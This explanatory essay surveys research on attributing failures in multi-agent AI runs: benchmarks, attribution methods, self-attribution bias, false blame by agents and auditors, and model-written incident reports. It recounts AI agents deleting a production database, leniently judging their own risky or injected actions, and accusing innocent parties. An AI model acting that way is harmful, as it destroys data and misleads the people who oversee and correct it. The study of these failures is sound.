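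Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified outsiders access to models' raw reasoning so that they can verify developers' claims about how well it can be monitored. The same access would let an investigator compare a disputed summary with what the acting agent wrote. This comparison is impossible when the agent wrote no reasoning, and OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks that way than earlier models could.

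## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Even with a complete and correctly labelled record of a failed run, someone still has to decide which agent and which step caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. It is hard partly because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, an agent can fail silently, and the effects of an early bad decision may only become visible many steps later. An ordinary program, by contrast, often stops with an error message where it goes wrong.

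### Two definitions of the decisive step

Much of the later research uses the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They consider runs in which exactly one agent acts at each step, and write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. An agent's mistake at step *t* is decisive if:

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

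Everything before step *t* stays the same in the corrected run, and the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If several mistakes meet this condition, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

Chen and colleagues use a different formula:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which every feasible continuation of steps 1 to *t* ends in failure

This is the run's point of no return. The phrase about adjusting later actions links the two definitions. If every agent acts correctly after a correction, fixing any mistake saves the run as long as it can still be saved. Every mistake up to the point of no return is therefore decisive in Zhang and colleagues' sense. They choose the first of these mistakes, while Chen and colleagues' formula gives the last. In a long run, the two could be dozens of steps apart.

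On a stricter reading of the 2025 definition, someone corrects only step *t* and the real agents continue from there, though they might make a new mistake. Because models choose their output partly at random, the same correction might succeed in 60 replays out of 100, and the definition sets no minimum success rate.

Chen and colleagues blame a missed error on the component whose explicit job is to catch it, but their formula leaves this rule out. In their example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, so they blame the verifier.

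### Three answers for the invented run

In the invented run, the agent mistakes the production database for a test system (step 2), the reviewing model approves the script that will delete it (step 5), and the agent runs the script (step 6).

| Rule | Decisive step | Who took it | What engineers might fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction saves the run | 2, the misreading | Acting agent | Confusing database names |
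| Earliest step after which every continuation fails | 6, the deletion | Acting agent | Deletion without a delay |
| A missed check is the checker's failure | 5, the approval | Reviewing model | The reviewer's instructions or choice of model |

Step 2 is the earliest step that could have caused the failure, because listing the databases at step 1 was not a mistake. If the agent had recognised the production database, it would have had no reason to write a script to delete it.

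The formula gives step 6 because the loss was still avoidable after the approval. The agent could have looked at the database again and stopped. If the harness had automatically run every approved script, the loss would have become unavoidable at the approval, and the formula would have given step 5. The checker rule gives step 5 in both cases because the reviewing model's job was to catch this kind of error.

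The formula's answer also depends on whether the company had a backup, which the transcript may not show. With a backup, engineers could have restored the database after step 6, so none of the six steps would have made the loss permanent. The deletion at PocketOS also looked permanent until Railway recovered the data.

None of these rules identifies the engineer who issued the access token, because the definitions cover only the steps of the run and the agents that took them. Yet the token would pass the same test as the misreading, since the agent could not have deleted the production database if the token had opened only test databases. If the definitions also covered earlier decisions, choosing the "earliest" would mean choosing the token over the misreading, and perhaps some still earlier decision over the token. Somebody has to decide how far back to look, and these definitions start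 at step 1.

Better evidence would not settle which of the three answers is right. Suppose engineers replayed the run perfectly and confirmed that correcting step 2, step 5 or step 6 would have saved the database. People who favoured different rules could accept these findings and still disagree about which step to call decisive, because they would be using different standards for assigning fault.

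The checker rule shows this most clearly. If the company had asked the reviewing model to check the script only for typing errors, the model could have approved the same script in the same words, and the agent would still have deleted the database. But because the reviewing model's duty was different, it would not have missed anything it was supposed to catch, and it would no longer be to blame under the rule. Zhang and colleagues' definition needs a standard too, because someone has to decide what counts as a mistake and what the correct action would have been.

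The rules serve different purposes. An engineer should look at the misreading to prevent such errors, and at the deletion to limit the damage, as Railway did when it added its 48-hour delay. A report can mislead if it applies one rule without stating it. "I deleted the production database because I mistook it for a test system" treats the misreading as the cause, and a reader can't tell that the reviewing model would be identified as the cause under another reasonable rule.

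### The 2025 starting point

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to test whether models could do this work. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer questions about the real world. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step for each failure. Each expert spent between 23 and 31 hours labelling and was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which the three then discussed until they agreed.

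The researchers had a model, mainly GPT-4o, search the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter logs, a model that read everything at once found the step in about 13% of cases, below the 19% expected from random guessing. On logs of 93 steps or more, all three methods scored close to zero.

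The verdicts were more useful taken together. Across the failures of one system with several specialised agents, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. The verdicts could therefore help an operator decide which agent to improve, even though they are too unreliable to explain any single failure.

### What raised the scores in 2026

Part of the improvement came from better models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer ones on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the shorter logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the longer ones. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o reached at most 25.5% on the shorter logs and 12.3% on the longer ones, the latter by combining two of the reading methods. The percentages for the longer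 logs imply a test set of only 28 runs, so one run changes a score by 3.6 points, but that is far too little to explain the difference.

Zheng and colleagues report that the weakest commercial model scored 25.0% on the longer logs, compared with 10.7% for the best of the much smaller open models. They describe the commercial models' lead as modest, but these scores suggest it was larger.

More complete records also helped. Chen and colleagues collected full traces of 220 failures, then removed everything except the agents' outputs. Accuracy in naming the agent fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in finding the step fell by almost half. Telling the model the correct answer to the original task raised step accuracy from 26.1% to 30.3%.

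Early mistakes remained especially hard to find. In one system's runs, Chen and colleagues' method located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a likely reason, which it calls downstream contamination. Later steps can look more faulty than the original mistake because the error carries over into them. In the invented run, a command that deletes the production database looks much more alarming than an earlier line describing it as a test system.

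One way to avoid being misled by late symptoms is to work out where each step got its information. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a model maps which earlier results each step used, picks out suspicious steps and traces how their effects spread. In one example from Who&When, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12. A second agent compared it with another ranking at step 16 but overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the system answered that the lists shared five films when they shared six. The retrieved table was correct, so the method traced the failure to step 16, as the experts had.

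An agent may introduce an error or repeat one it received, so knowing where information came from is not always enough to find the cause of a failure. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore audits individual handoffs. For each selected pair of steps, a model judges whether the later step used the earlier step's output correctly, introduced an error, passed on an existing error or repaired it. In the paper's example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. A final judgement, based on the whole run, can overrule the audits.

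Guo and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. A map of the dependencies between steps gave mixed results when used alone. Adding the audits raised step accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on each of the four sets of runs. On three of the sets, auditing only the most likely 13% to 23% of handoffs worked at least as well as auditing all of them.

In the invented run, the acting agent misread a list of databases, and the reviewing model accepted a script based on that misreading. An audit of this kind could distinguish what each one did, but it would still need a rule for deciding which to blame.

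Another approach is to check what went wrong before deciding which agent was at fault. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a list of hypotheses, such as that some agent departed from the task's requirements. The model checks each one against the whole run and names an agent only for those that the run supports. This made models better at identifying error types, but had mixed effects on how well they identified agents. On Who&When, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for error types rose from 11.1 to 12.9 out of 100, while its score for agents fell from 53.1 to 49.1.

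Researchers have also trained small models specifically for attribution. The model in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found the faulty step in 63.3% of runs from the collection it was trained on, but in only 20.1% of runs from Who&When, which was not in its training data. Even so, adding its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt almost doubled the larger model's accuracy on Who&When.

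| Added help | Test runs | Step accuracy without it | Step accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' inputs and system information | 220 failures with full traces | 17% | 30% |
| Replay of suspicious steps | The same 220 failures | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| Tracing how errors spread | Who&When | 17.9% | 52.7% |
| Dependency map and handoff audits | Five sets of runs | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Predictions from a small trained model | Who&When | 22.3% | 43.5% |

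The rows come from different models and test conditions, so they show what each kind of help added, not which is best. The third row also somewhat overstates its method's advantage, because the comparison is with a model that read the whole log at once. The strongest rival method that Deng and colleagues tested with the same model scored 43.5%. Plain reading of the log does particularly poorly on some benchmarks. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that its step accuracy was 2% to 4% on another benchmark, compared with 28% to 31% for a more structured analysis.

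### Natural failures and planted ones

The highest scores come from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers replay part of a recorded run and then inject one error. Deng and colleagues' method found the faulty step in 80.3% of a sample of these runs, compared with 52.7% of the natural failures in the original Who&When.

Guo and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because both benchmarks include runs of the same system, Magentic-One. Their method found 80.9% of the planted errors in that system but only 31.0% of the decisive steps in its natural failures. Run length probably accounts for part of this gap, since accuracy on the planted errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. Natural failures can also contain several interacting mistakes instead of a single known error. The lower figure is therefore probably the better guide to how well the method would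 work after a real accident.

Planted errors can also leave clues that let a model find them without diagnosing the failure. The Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro contain a ledger of the coordinating agent's instructions. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs, the planted step was the only one that didn't match its ledger entry. A model could have found the error just by comparing each step with the ledger, so the researchers removed the ledger before testing.

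An important advantage of planted errors is that researchers have some evidence of their effects. The labels in the original Who&When come from experts who read the logs and judged what a correction would have achieved, but nobody made the corrections and ran the systems again. A score of 52.7% therefore measures agreement with the experts, who may have been wrong about what would have made a run succeed.

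Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers often define causes by what would have happened otherwise, but label them by reading what did happen. Reading a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. The paper proposes restoring the system to an earlier moment, changing only the suspected cause and letting the same agent continue.

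In an experiment they cite, agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each attempt started from a clean copy, but 36.5% when they started from whatever the earlier repairs had left behind. Without that comparison, someone who read only the later, failed attempts could easily have blamed the agent that made them.

Restoring a system accurately is hard, and several replays can match one another but still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases, and in 20 when tools failed more often. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. The final result was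 the same in every case, and the test involved no language model, so it is unclear how often this would mislead an investigator.

In the replays that added three percentage points in the table, Chen and colleagues changed the input at a suspicious step and watched only the next three steps, without running the task to the end. They explain that many failures come from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step may not save the run. If that is right, some failures have no decisive step in the strict sense, but a benchmark that requires one will still label a step as decisive.

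### What the models compute but don't report

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models that named the wrong step had still computed information that could identify the right one. They ran the logs through seven small open models, recorded the activations at the end of each step and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the decisive step from them. With Qwen 7B on the shorter logs, the probe chose the correct step 47.6% of the time, while the model's best result when asked directly was 14.3%.

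The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", and they tried to narrow it without retraining the models. They identified the parts of each network whose attention most often focused on the decisive step, and the parts that most influenced the step number in the answer. They then used the step the first group focused on to steer the second group. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2%, which is good evidence that the network contained useful information its ordinary answers did not reflect.

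"Knows" is too strong, however. The probe learned from labelled examples, while the model had to answer without any, so training may explain part of the gap. The probe also had no information about later steps, because in models of this kind the activations at the end of a step can depend only on the text up to that point. A probe might detect that a step looks wrong, but it can't determine from those activations whether a later agent repaired the mistake or whether correcting it would have prevented the failure.

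Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found less optimistic results in *ReCast*, where activations separated root causes from other steps only to a limited degree. The two results are compatible, since even the probe on Qwen 7B was wrong more than half the time. Zheng and colleagues probed only models with at most seven billion parameters, and the best commercial models matched or beat those probes when asked directly. Whether the commercial models have a similar gap is unknown.

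### Several reasonable answers and one place to start

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that looking for a single correct step is a mistake. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs, marking every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explaining why and describing what the agent should have done. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert.

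Some of these disagreements were about strategy. In one example, an agent starts by writing code, which one analyst considers acceptable and another considers a mistake because they expect agents to search the web first. Both can defend their view, and a benchmark that accepts only one would count the other as an error.

The experts probably disagreed partly because In and colleagues deliberately gave them no common standard. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a shared definition, and those annotators agreed much better even before discussing their answers, scoring 0.64 for steps, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But this also supports In and colleagues' main point, since the annotators needed the researchers to choose a rule for them.

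In and colleagues claim that models only seemed bad at attribution because the benchmarks were too rigid. They asked each model the same question three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared the ranking with the experts'. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. On the shorter runs, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31. The models clearly do much better than chance, but 0.44 is still far from a perfect match with the experts. A model's three answers also may not represent different perspectives, because they could differ by chance alone.

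The usual reply, which In and colleagues accept, is that an engineer has to start somewhere. They recommend starting with the steps that most experts or models agree on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar practice among software developers, who note the first failure in each of a hundred or more runs, group these failures into five to ten themes and begin with the most frequent. It also advises keeping people involved in attributing failures.

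A fixed rule works well for this purpose. If everyone marks the first mistake, the counts are comparable from month to month, and it doesn't matter much that people using another rule would mark a different step in some runs. The argument is weaker for a single serious accident, where the company can fix more than one thing. After the invented run, it could rename the database, test the reviewing model and add a delay before deletions, all in the same week. It would have to look beyond the log to discover the problem with the token, because experts and models can only mark the steps they are shown.

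## Leniency, false accusation and blame passed to others

Some mistakes about blame are random and would average out over repeated judgements, but others go in the same direction each time. A model may judge an action too leniently because the action appears in its own turn, or it may accuse the same agent whatever the evidence. Blame can also shift from a person to a machine, or the reverse. These errors have different causes, so correcting one may not correct the others.

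### Rating the same action in a different place

In the invented run, a second model checked the deletion script. Many coding agents check their own work instead. The agent writes a change, and the software then prompts it in the same conversation to judge whether the change is safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how this affects the verdict. Self-attribution bias means judging an action more kindly because it is presented as one's own.

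The researchers kept the action the same and changed where the model encountered it. In the baseline, the action was in a user's message in a new conversation. In a second format, it was in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it within a single response. The model rated either correctness or risk from 0 to 10. The tasks included bug fixes from SWE-bench, code with security flaws that the model wrote because it followed malicious comments planted in the files, and an email scenario where an assistant could leak confidential documents.

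All the models tested showed the bias in at least some tasks. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. In the email scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Large swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently help.

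The bias raises ratings of bad work more than ratings of good work, so an operator can't correct for it simply by demanding a higher score before approving anything. Khullar and colleagues measured this using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The chance of ranking a failing patch above a working one therefore rose from about 1% in a new conversation to about 8% and 11% respectively in the other two cases.

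### Stated authorship and real authorship

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models go easy on work they are told is theirs. They left insecure patches in the user's message and changed only the statement about who wrote them. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author.

The models also rated each other's patches when these appeared in assistant turns. They were lenient mainly toward patches they had written themselves, and the leniency often disappeared when another model had written the patch. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both assistant-turn formats. On coding tasks, a patch's position in the conversation therefore matters much more than a statement about its author, but position has its full effect only when the model is rating its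 own work.

The pattern was less clear in a test of 200 ready-made situations, such as scam emails and malware pop-ups, where none of the models had generated the actions. Some models still rated an action as noticeably less risky when it appeared in an assistant turn, so position alone can be enough to make a model more lenient.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model can process its own text differently without recognising it as its own. This might explain the leniency, but Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work. The leniency is also separate from some models' tendency to claim successful runs as their own, which is a mistake about who acted rather than how good the action was.

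### Where to put a transcript for judging

These results suggest that an operator who wants a model's verdict on a run should open a new conversation and paste the transcript into the user's turn. Asking "how risky was that?" at the end of the original session takes less computation, because the server can reuse earlier results, but the answer is likely to be too lenient. Adding a sentence that another model did the work is a poor substitute for moving the text, since such statements barely changed the ratings where the researchers tried them.

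A model is most likely to give a grounded explanation of its actions in the original session, but it also judges them most leniently there. An investigator could ask the model in the original session why it acted, then ask in a new session how serious the action was.

The coding results suggest that a model taking over partway through a run may judge its predecessor's turns fairly strictly, because it did not write them. The results on scam emails and pop-ups are a reason to move the transcript anyway.

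A company can also overestimate its reviewing model by testing it only on a fixed collection of bad patches from other sources. The reviewer may look nearly perfect on those but do worse on patches it wrote itself, so the company needs to include the reviewer's own output in the test.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and did not study long runs or compaction. Some software puts the compacted history into a user's message, which might make an agent judge its earlier work more strictly.

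### Six agents that blamed the first link

A reviewer can let a bad action pass out of leniency, or make a false accusation that sends engineers to repair the wrong thing. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, studied how such accusations arise and spread in a simulated supply chain with six steps: certifying raw material, manufacture, inspection, freight, a distributor's intake and a shop's intake. One agent handled each step and then filed a report stating whether anything was wrong, what kind of problem it was, which step the agent suspected and what the evidence was.

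Arslan planted one defect, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document, at one of the first five links. The defect started at each link in 96 of the 480 basic cases, and every case had a matching case with no defect. Each company's agent worked through its own server, which gave it only the information for its position. All the agents in a chain used the same model, either GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

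The experiment was originally meant to test whether agents that shared responsibility would raise fewer alarms as the number of companies grew, but Arslan found no such effect. The results on whom the agents accused are more useful.

When a document was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini named the first link in 95% of cases. As the defects were spread evenly over five links, an agent that always blamed the first would be right 20% of the time without using any evidence. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this habit from a poor but genuine attempt to find the cause, so Arslan also calculated mutual information, which measures how much an accusation reduces uncertainty about the true origin:

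information = uncertainty before the accusation − uncertainty after it

The information in accusations is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of five equally likely links takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. An accuser that is always right provides all 2.3 bits, while one that always names the first link provides none. For missing documents, GPT-4.1 Mini's accusations provided 0.046 bits, about 2% of the maximum, and Claude Haiku 4.5's provided 0.715 bits, about 31%.

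The agents could leave the suspected origin blank, but they did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of the reports in which they raised an alarm. Even GPT-4.1 Mini, whose accusations were almost worthless, nearly always named a culprit.

### Why self-excuse is a doubtful explanation

In chains with six companies, GPT-4.1 Mini's agents correctly identified the origin of the fault in 37.2% of cases when it lay with another company, but in only 6.1% when it lay with their own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%. At first this looked like self-protection.

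Arslan rejected this explanation because of the agents' positions in the chain. An agent at the faulty link finds the defect in the material it receives, so it has a reason to look upstream. In chains where one company ran all six links, leaving no other company to blame, accuracy one step after the defect still varied from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on where the defect was. Accuracy at matching positions was similar whether one company or three ran the chain (97.7% and 97.6% in one position, 16.4% and 17.3% in another).

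This is good evidence against loyalty to a company, but weaker evidence against an agent going easy on its own step. The agent at the faulty link is always both the one to blame and the one that sees the defect arrive, so comparing companies can't separate the effects of those two facts.

GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link 97% of the time when a quality-control approval was missing and 88% of the time when a final release check was missing. It therefore wasn't blaming whichever role normally produced the missing document, a possibility Arslan had considered. The experiment doesn't establish why the model favoured the first link, but an answer that hardly varied can be explained without assuming a motive.

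### How an auditor repeats an accusation

Arslan then gave the agents' reports to an auditor, a Qwen model that had not taken part, and asked it where the defect had entered. In 95% of cases, it chose a link that at least one agent had suggested. When none of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had suggested the right link, the auditor found that link in 4.1% of cases from the reports and in 60.3% of the same cases from the original documents.

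To find out how much the agents' opinions contributed to this, Arslan deleted only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from each report. The table shows how often the auditor named the correct link.

| Model in the chain | Did any agent suggest the true origin? | With the clause | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
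| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Removing the clause makes the auditor more accurate when the agents are wrong and less accurate when they are right, so the overall effect depends on how often the agents are wrong. With the figures in the table, the gain and loss cancel out when the agents are wrong about a quarter of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents were wrong in 27% of the compared cases, and removing the clause barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy (63.2% with it, 63.5% without).

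In a second simulation, with six software vendors instead of a supply chain, removing the clause raised accuracy by 48 and 61 percentage points when the agents were wrong and did not clearly lower it when they were right. More capable auditors also had the problem. When GPT-4.1 Mini's agents were wrong, GPT-5 found the true origin in 5.0% of cases with the clause and 28.1% without it. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 13.5% with the clause and 52.5% without it.

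The auditor rarely accused anyone unless an agent had raised an alarm first. When there was no defect and every agent stayed silent, it accused nobody in 7,996 cases. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini's chains and 62.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5's.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. These figures come from a prompt that said there might be no defect. An earlier prompt said there was one, and the auditor accepted this in 62.3% and 83.3% of the cases with no defect and no alarm. Arslan treats this as compliance with a false instruction and draws no conclusion about invented accusations. That is fair, but an operator who asks "which agent caused the fault?" gives much the same instruction. It would be safer to ask whether any agent was at fault, and to show the auditor the documents and commands before the agents'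 opinions of them.

### When agents vote on their own failure

Agents that took part in a run can be better at finding the fault than an outsider, though Arslan's often gave poor accounts of what happened. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had the agents from a failed run vote on what caused the failure. Each agent first wrote a private assessment of its own behaviour and the others'. The agents then read one another's assessments, questioned one another and voted in private. The researchers compared the vote with the judgement of a single outside evaluator that ran on the same model and read the whole record at once.

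The researchers used 121 failures from Who&When and two systems with planted faults. RehabTeam simulates a clinic where three agents plan robot-assisted walking therapy for children. In TradingAgents, twelve agents research and trade shares. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method identified exactly the right source or sources. "Separate votes" means that each agent wrote its own assessment and voted without reading or questioning the others'.

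| Test | Model | Outside evaluator | Separate votes | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6% | 55.4% | 57.9% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5% | 47.9% | 53.7% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| RehabTeam | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3% | 63.3% | 42.0% |
| RehabTeam | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 46.7% | 29.3% |
| RehabTeam | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 30.7% | 18.7% |
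| TradingAgents | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 66.7% |
| TradingAgents | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| TradingAgents | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The full procedure beat the outside evaluator in eight of the nine rows, and separate votes beat the evaluator in all nine. On RehabTeam and TradingAgents, separate votes also beat the full procedure, which cost far more to run. On Who&When, discussion made no significant difference.

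Discussion did harm in TradingAgents. The system's data feed included financial results from after the simulated date, an error unrelated to the planted faults. Many agents mentioned it in their assessments, which drew suspicion to the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used the feed. After reading the assessments, most agents kept their own suspect but added one that many others had named. With GPT-OSS 120B, agents kept the real culprit but added an innocent suspect in 82% of the votes, and accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 34.3%. The questioning that followed recovered only part of the loss.

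Private assessment helped partly because it led agents to accuse fewer suspects. When GPT-OSS 20B's agents voted on TradingAgents straight from the log, they marked an average of 7.6 of the 15 possible sources. When they wrote an assessment first, they marked an average of 0.5, and 55% of them accused nobody. Most of the remaining accusations were correct. In Arslan's supply chain, by contrast, an agent that raised an alarm almost always named an origin.

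Taking part therefore seems to help when agents judge separately and can abstain, and to do harm when they read one another's suspicions first. Voting also limits the damage from leniency, because an agent that clears itself of blame casts only one of twelve votes, whereas it would decide the result if it were the only reviewer.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of having taken part. The vote count selected as many suspects as there were faults, so agents that named both the culprit and an innocent colleague could still produce a correct result. The outside evaluator was wrong if it gave the same answer, because its list had to match exactly. The separate votes also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the evaluator on the two systems with planted faults. A fairer test would use as many outside models as there were agents, each voting separately.

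An outside evaluator that had no part in the run can still tend to blame one particular agent. In the 85 TradingAgents trials per model where the Fundamentals Analyst was innocent, the evaluator named that agent 42 times with DeepSeek, 68 times with GPT-OSS 120B and 36 times with GPT-OSS 20B.

### Machines that overlook a person's part

In some of the RehabTeam trials, one of the planted sources of the fault was a parent who pressed the team to hold more therapy sessions than the protocol allowed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran 50 such trials per model with the full procedure. The agents blamed the fault on the parent in 31 trials with DeepSeek, five with GPT-OSS 120B and none with GPT-OSS 20B.

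This could mean that some models are reluctant to blame people. But an agent that gave in to the parent's pressure also made a mistake, and the vote may have gone to the agent as the professional who should have refused. Responsibility depends partly on whose job it was to prevent the error, as with the reviewing model in the invented run.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it acted on its own or on orders. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models lead a criminal team through simulated thefts, kidnappings and riots. They then showed the models lists of actions from the logs and asked whether the actions were best attributed to explicit user instructions or to the model's own decision. The models could also answer that the actions had never happened, or decline to answer.

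The researchers varied the stakes. In some prompts, they claimed that a user had carried out the plans in the real world. In some, they said that responsibility would go to the user if the user had directed the details. The log stayed the same, so a model that changed its answer after reading the second statement would be responding to the consequences rather than the log.

Neither of the two main answers, "decided autonomously" and "user instruction", is fully accurate. Tang and colleagues count "decided autonomously" as consistent with the log, but they had assigned every crime, and their instructions required the model to propose actions even if these caused harm. The user set the goal and the model worked out how to reach it, but that answer was not an option. A model that chose "user instruction" may have been describing its assignment rather than passing on the blame. The paper shows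 the answers to this question only in a chart. The percentages in its text are for a different question, whether the model admits that it produced the listed actions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no valid answer in any run when the prompt claimed that the crimes had been real. It refused no matter which model's log the researchers showed it, so it was probably reacting to the subject rather than trying to avoid blame.

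### People who share blame with an AI

People also judge their own part differently when an AI is involved. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2024) reports three studies with 1,259 participants in total. Two of the studies compared how people judged themselves with how they judged someone else in the same situation.

In the first study, 391 people imagined that either they or a person called Alex had chosen the "Assertive" setting on a self-driving car, which then hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 (very bad, a lot of blame) to 50, they gave themselves an average of −32.6 and Alex −36.0. They also rated the car's awareness and agency slightly higher when they were its owner (3.9 out of 7, against 3.5). The researchers used this rating as a stand-in for the car's responsibility.

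The second study provides stronger evidence because the researchers changed the AI's part in the decision. Its 587 participants imagined that they or somebody else consulted an AI adviser called Delphi before deciding how to share ten dollars with a stranger. The table shows the participants' average judgements of a person who kept eight dollars.

| Delphi's advice on keeping eight dollars | Judging oneself | Judging another person |
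|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People were easier on themselves than on others when Delphi had approved the selfish choice, and harder on themselves when it had objected. This fits the idea that people use an AI's approval as an excuse, though the participants never rated Delphi's responsibility directly.

The third study compared judgements of someone of the participant's own gender with judgements of someone of the other gender, rather than asking participants to judge themselves. With Delphi's approval, the average was −0.5 for the participant's own gender and −7.6 for the other. Without an AI, the averages were −9.9 and −8.6. The statistical tests for these two comparisons appear to be swapped, since the paper reports the larger difference as non-significant and the smaller one as significant.

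All three studies used imagined situations in which nobody had anything to lose, but the second resembles a common situation at work. An engineer who runs a risky script after a reviewing model has approved it has the same excuse as the participants whose selfish choice Delphi had called ethical. If the script causes an accident, someone else reviewing it may give that approval much less weight than the engineer does.

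## Incident reports written by models

After a serious accident, someone usually has to combine the logs, the agents' explanations and people's memories into one document. Software engineers call this a postmortem, and it covers what happened, why, and what will change. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on running large systems, lists data loss of any kind among the usual reasons to write one. Some companies now have a model write the first draft.

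### Why engineers stopped assigning blame

Google asks people writing incident reports to find the causes without accusing any person or team, and to assume that everybody did the right thing with the information they had. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, first published on the online marketplace's engineering blog, explains why. The engineers closest to an accident can describe what they did, saw and expected to happen, but they leave those details out if they fear punishment. Managers then learn less about how people really work, weaknesses stay hidden, and the next accident becomes more likely. Engineers who speak freely still have to help fix what went wrong.

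An agent has no job to lose, so a promise not to punish it won't make its account more complete. The promise still matters because the people around the agent can fear punishment. In the invented run, the company needs the engineer who issued the access token to explain it, but that engineer may welcome a report that blames the agent, and nobody is likely to object on the agent's behalf.

Google's other argument, that "you can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems", also applies to agents. Criticizing a model in a report won't prevent the next deletion, but giving it a token with narrower permissions might.

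### What a model's draft can and can't do

*I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), an engineer's post on the blog Surfing Complexity, accepts using models to gather data but objects to having them write the report. People who explain an incident in their own words discover what they don't understand about it. If a model writes the explanation, nobody has to check whether it fits the evidence, and a reader who doesn't know the details will probably find it convincing even if the model invented a connection between two systems or missed a real one. Programmers can test code, and a wrong diagnosis during an outage leaves the service broken, but a wrong postmortem has no immediate consequence that would expose the mistake.

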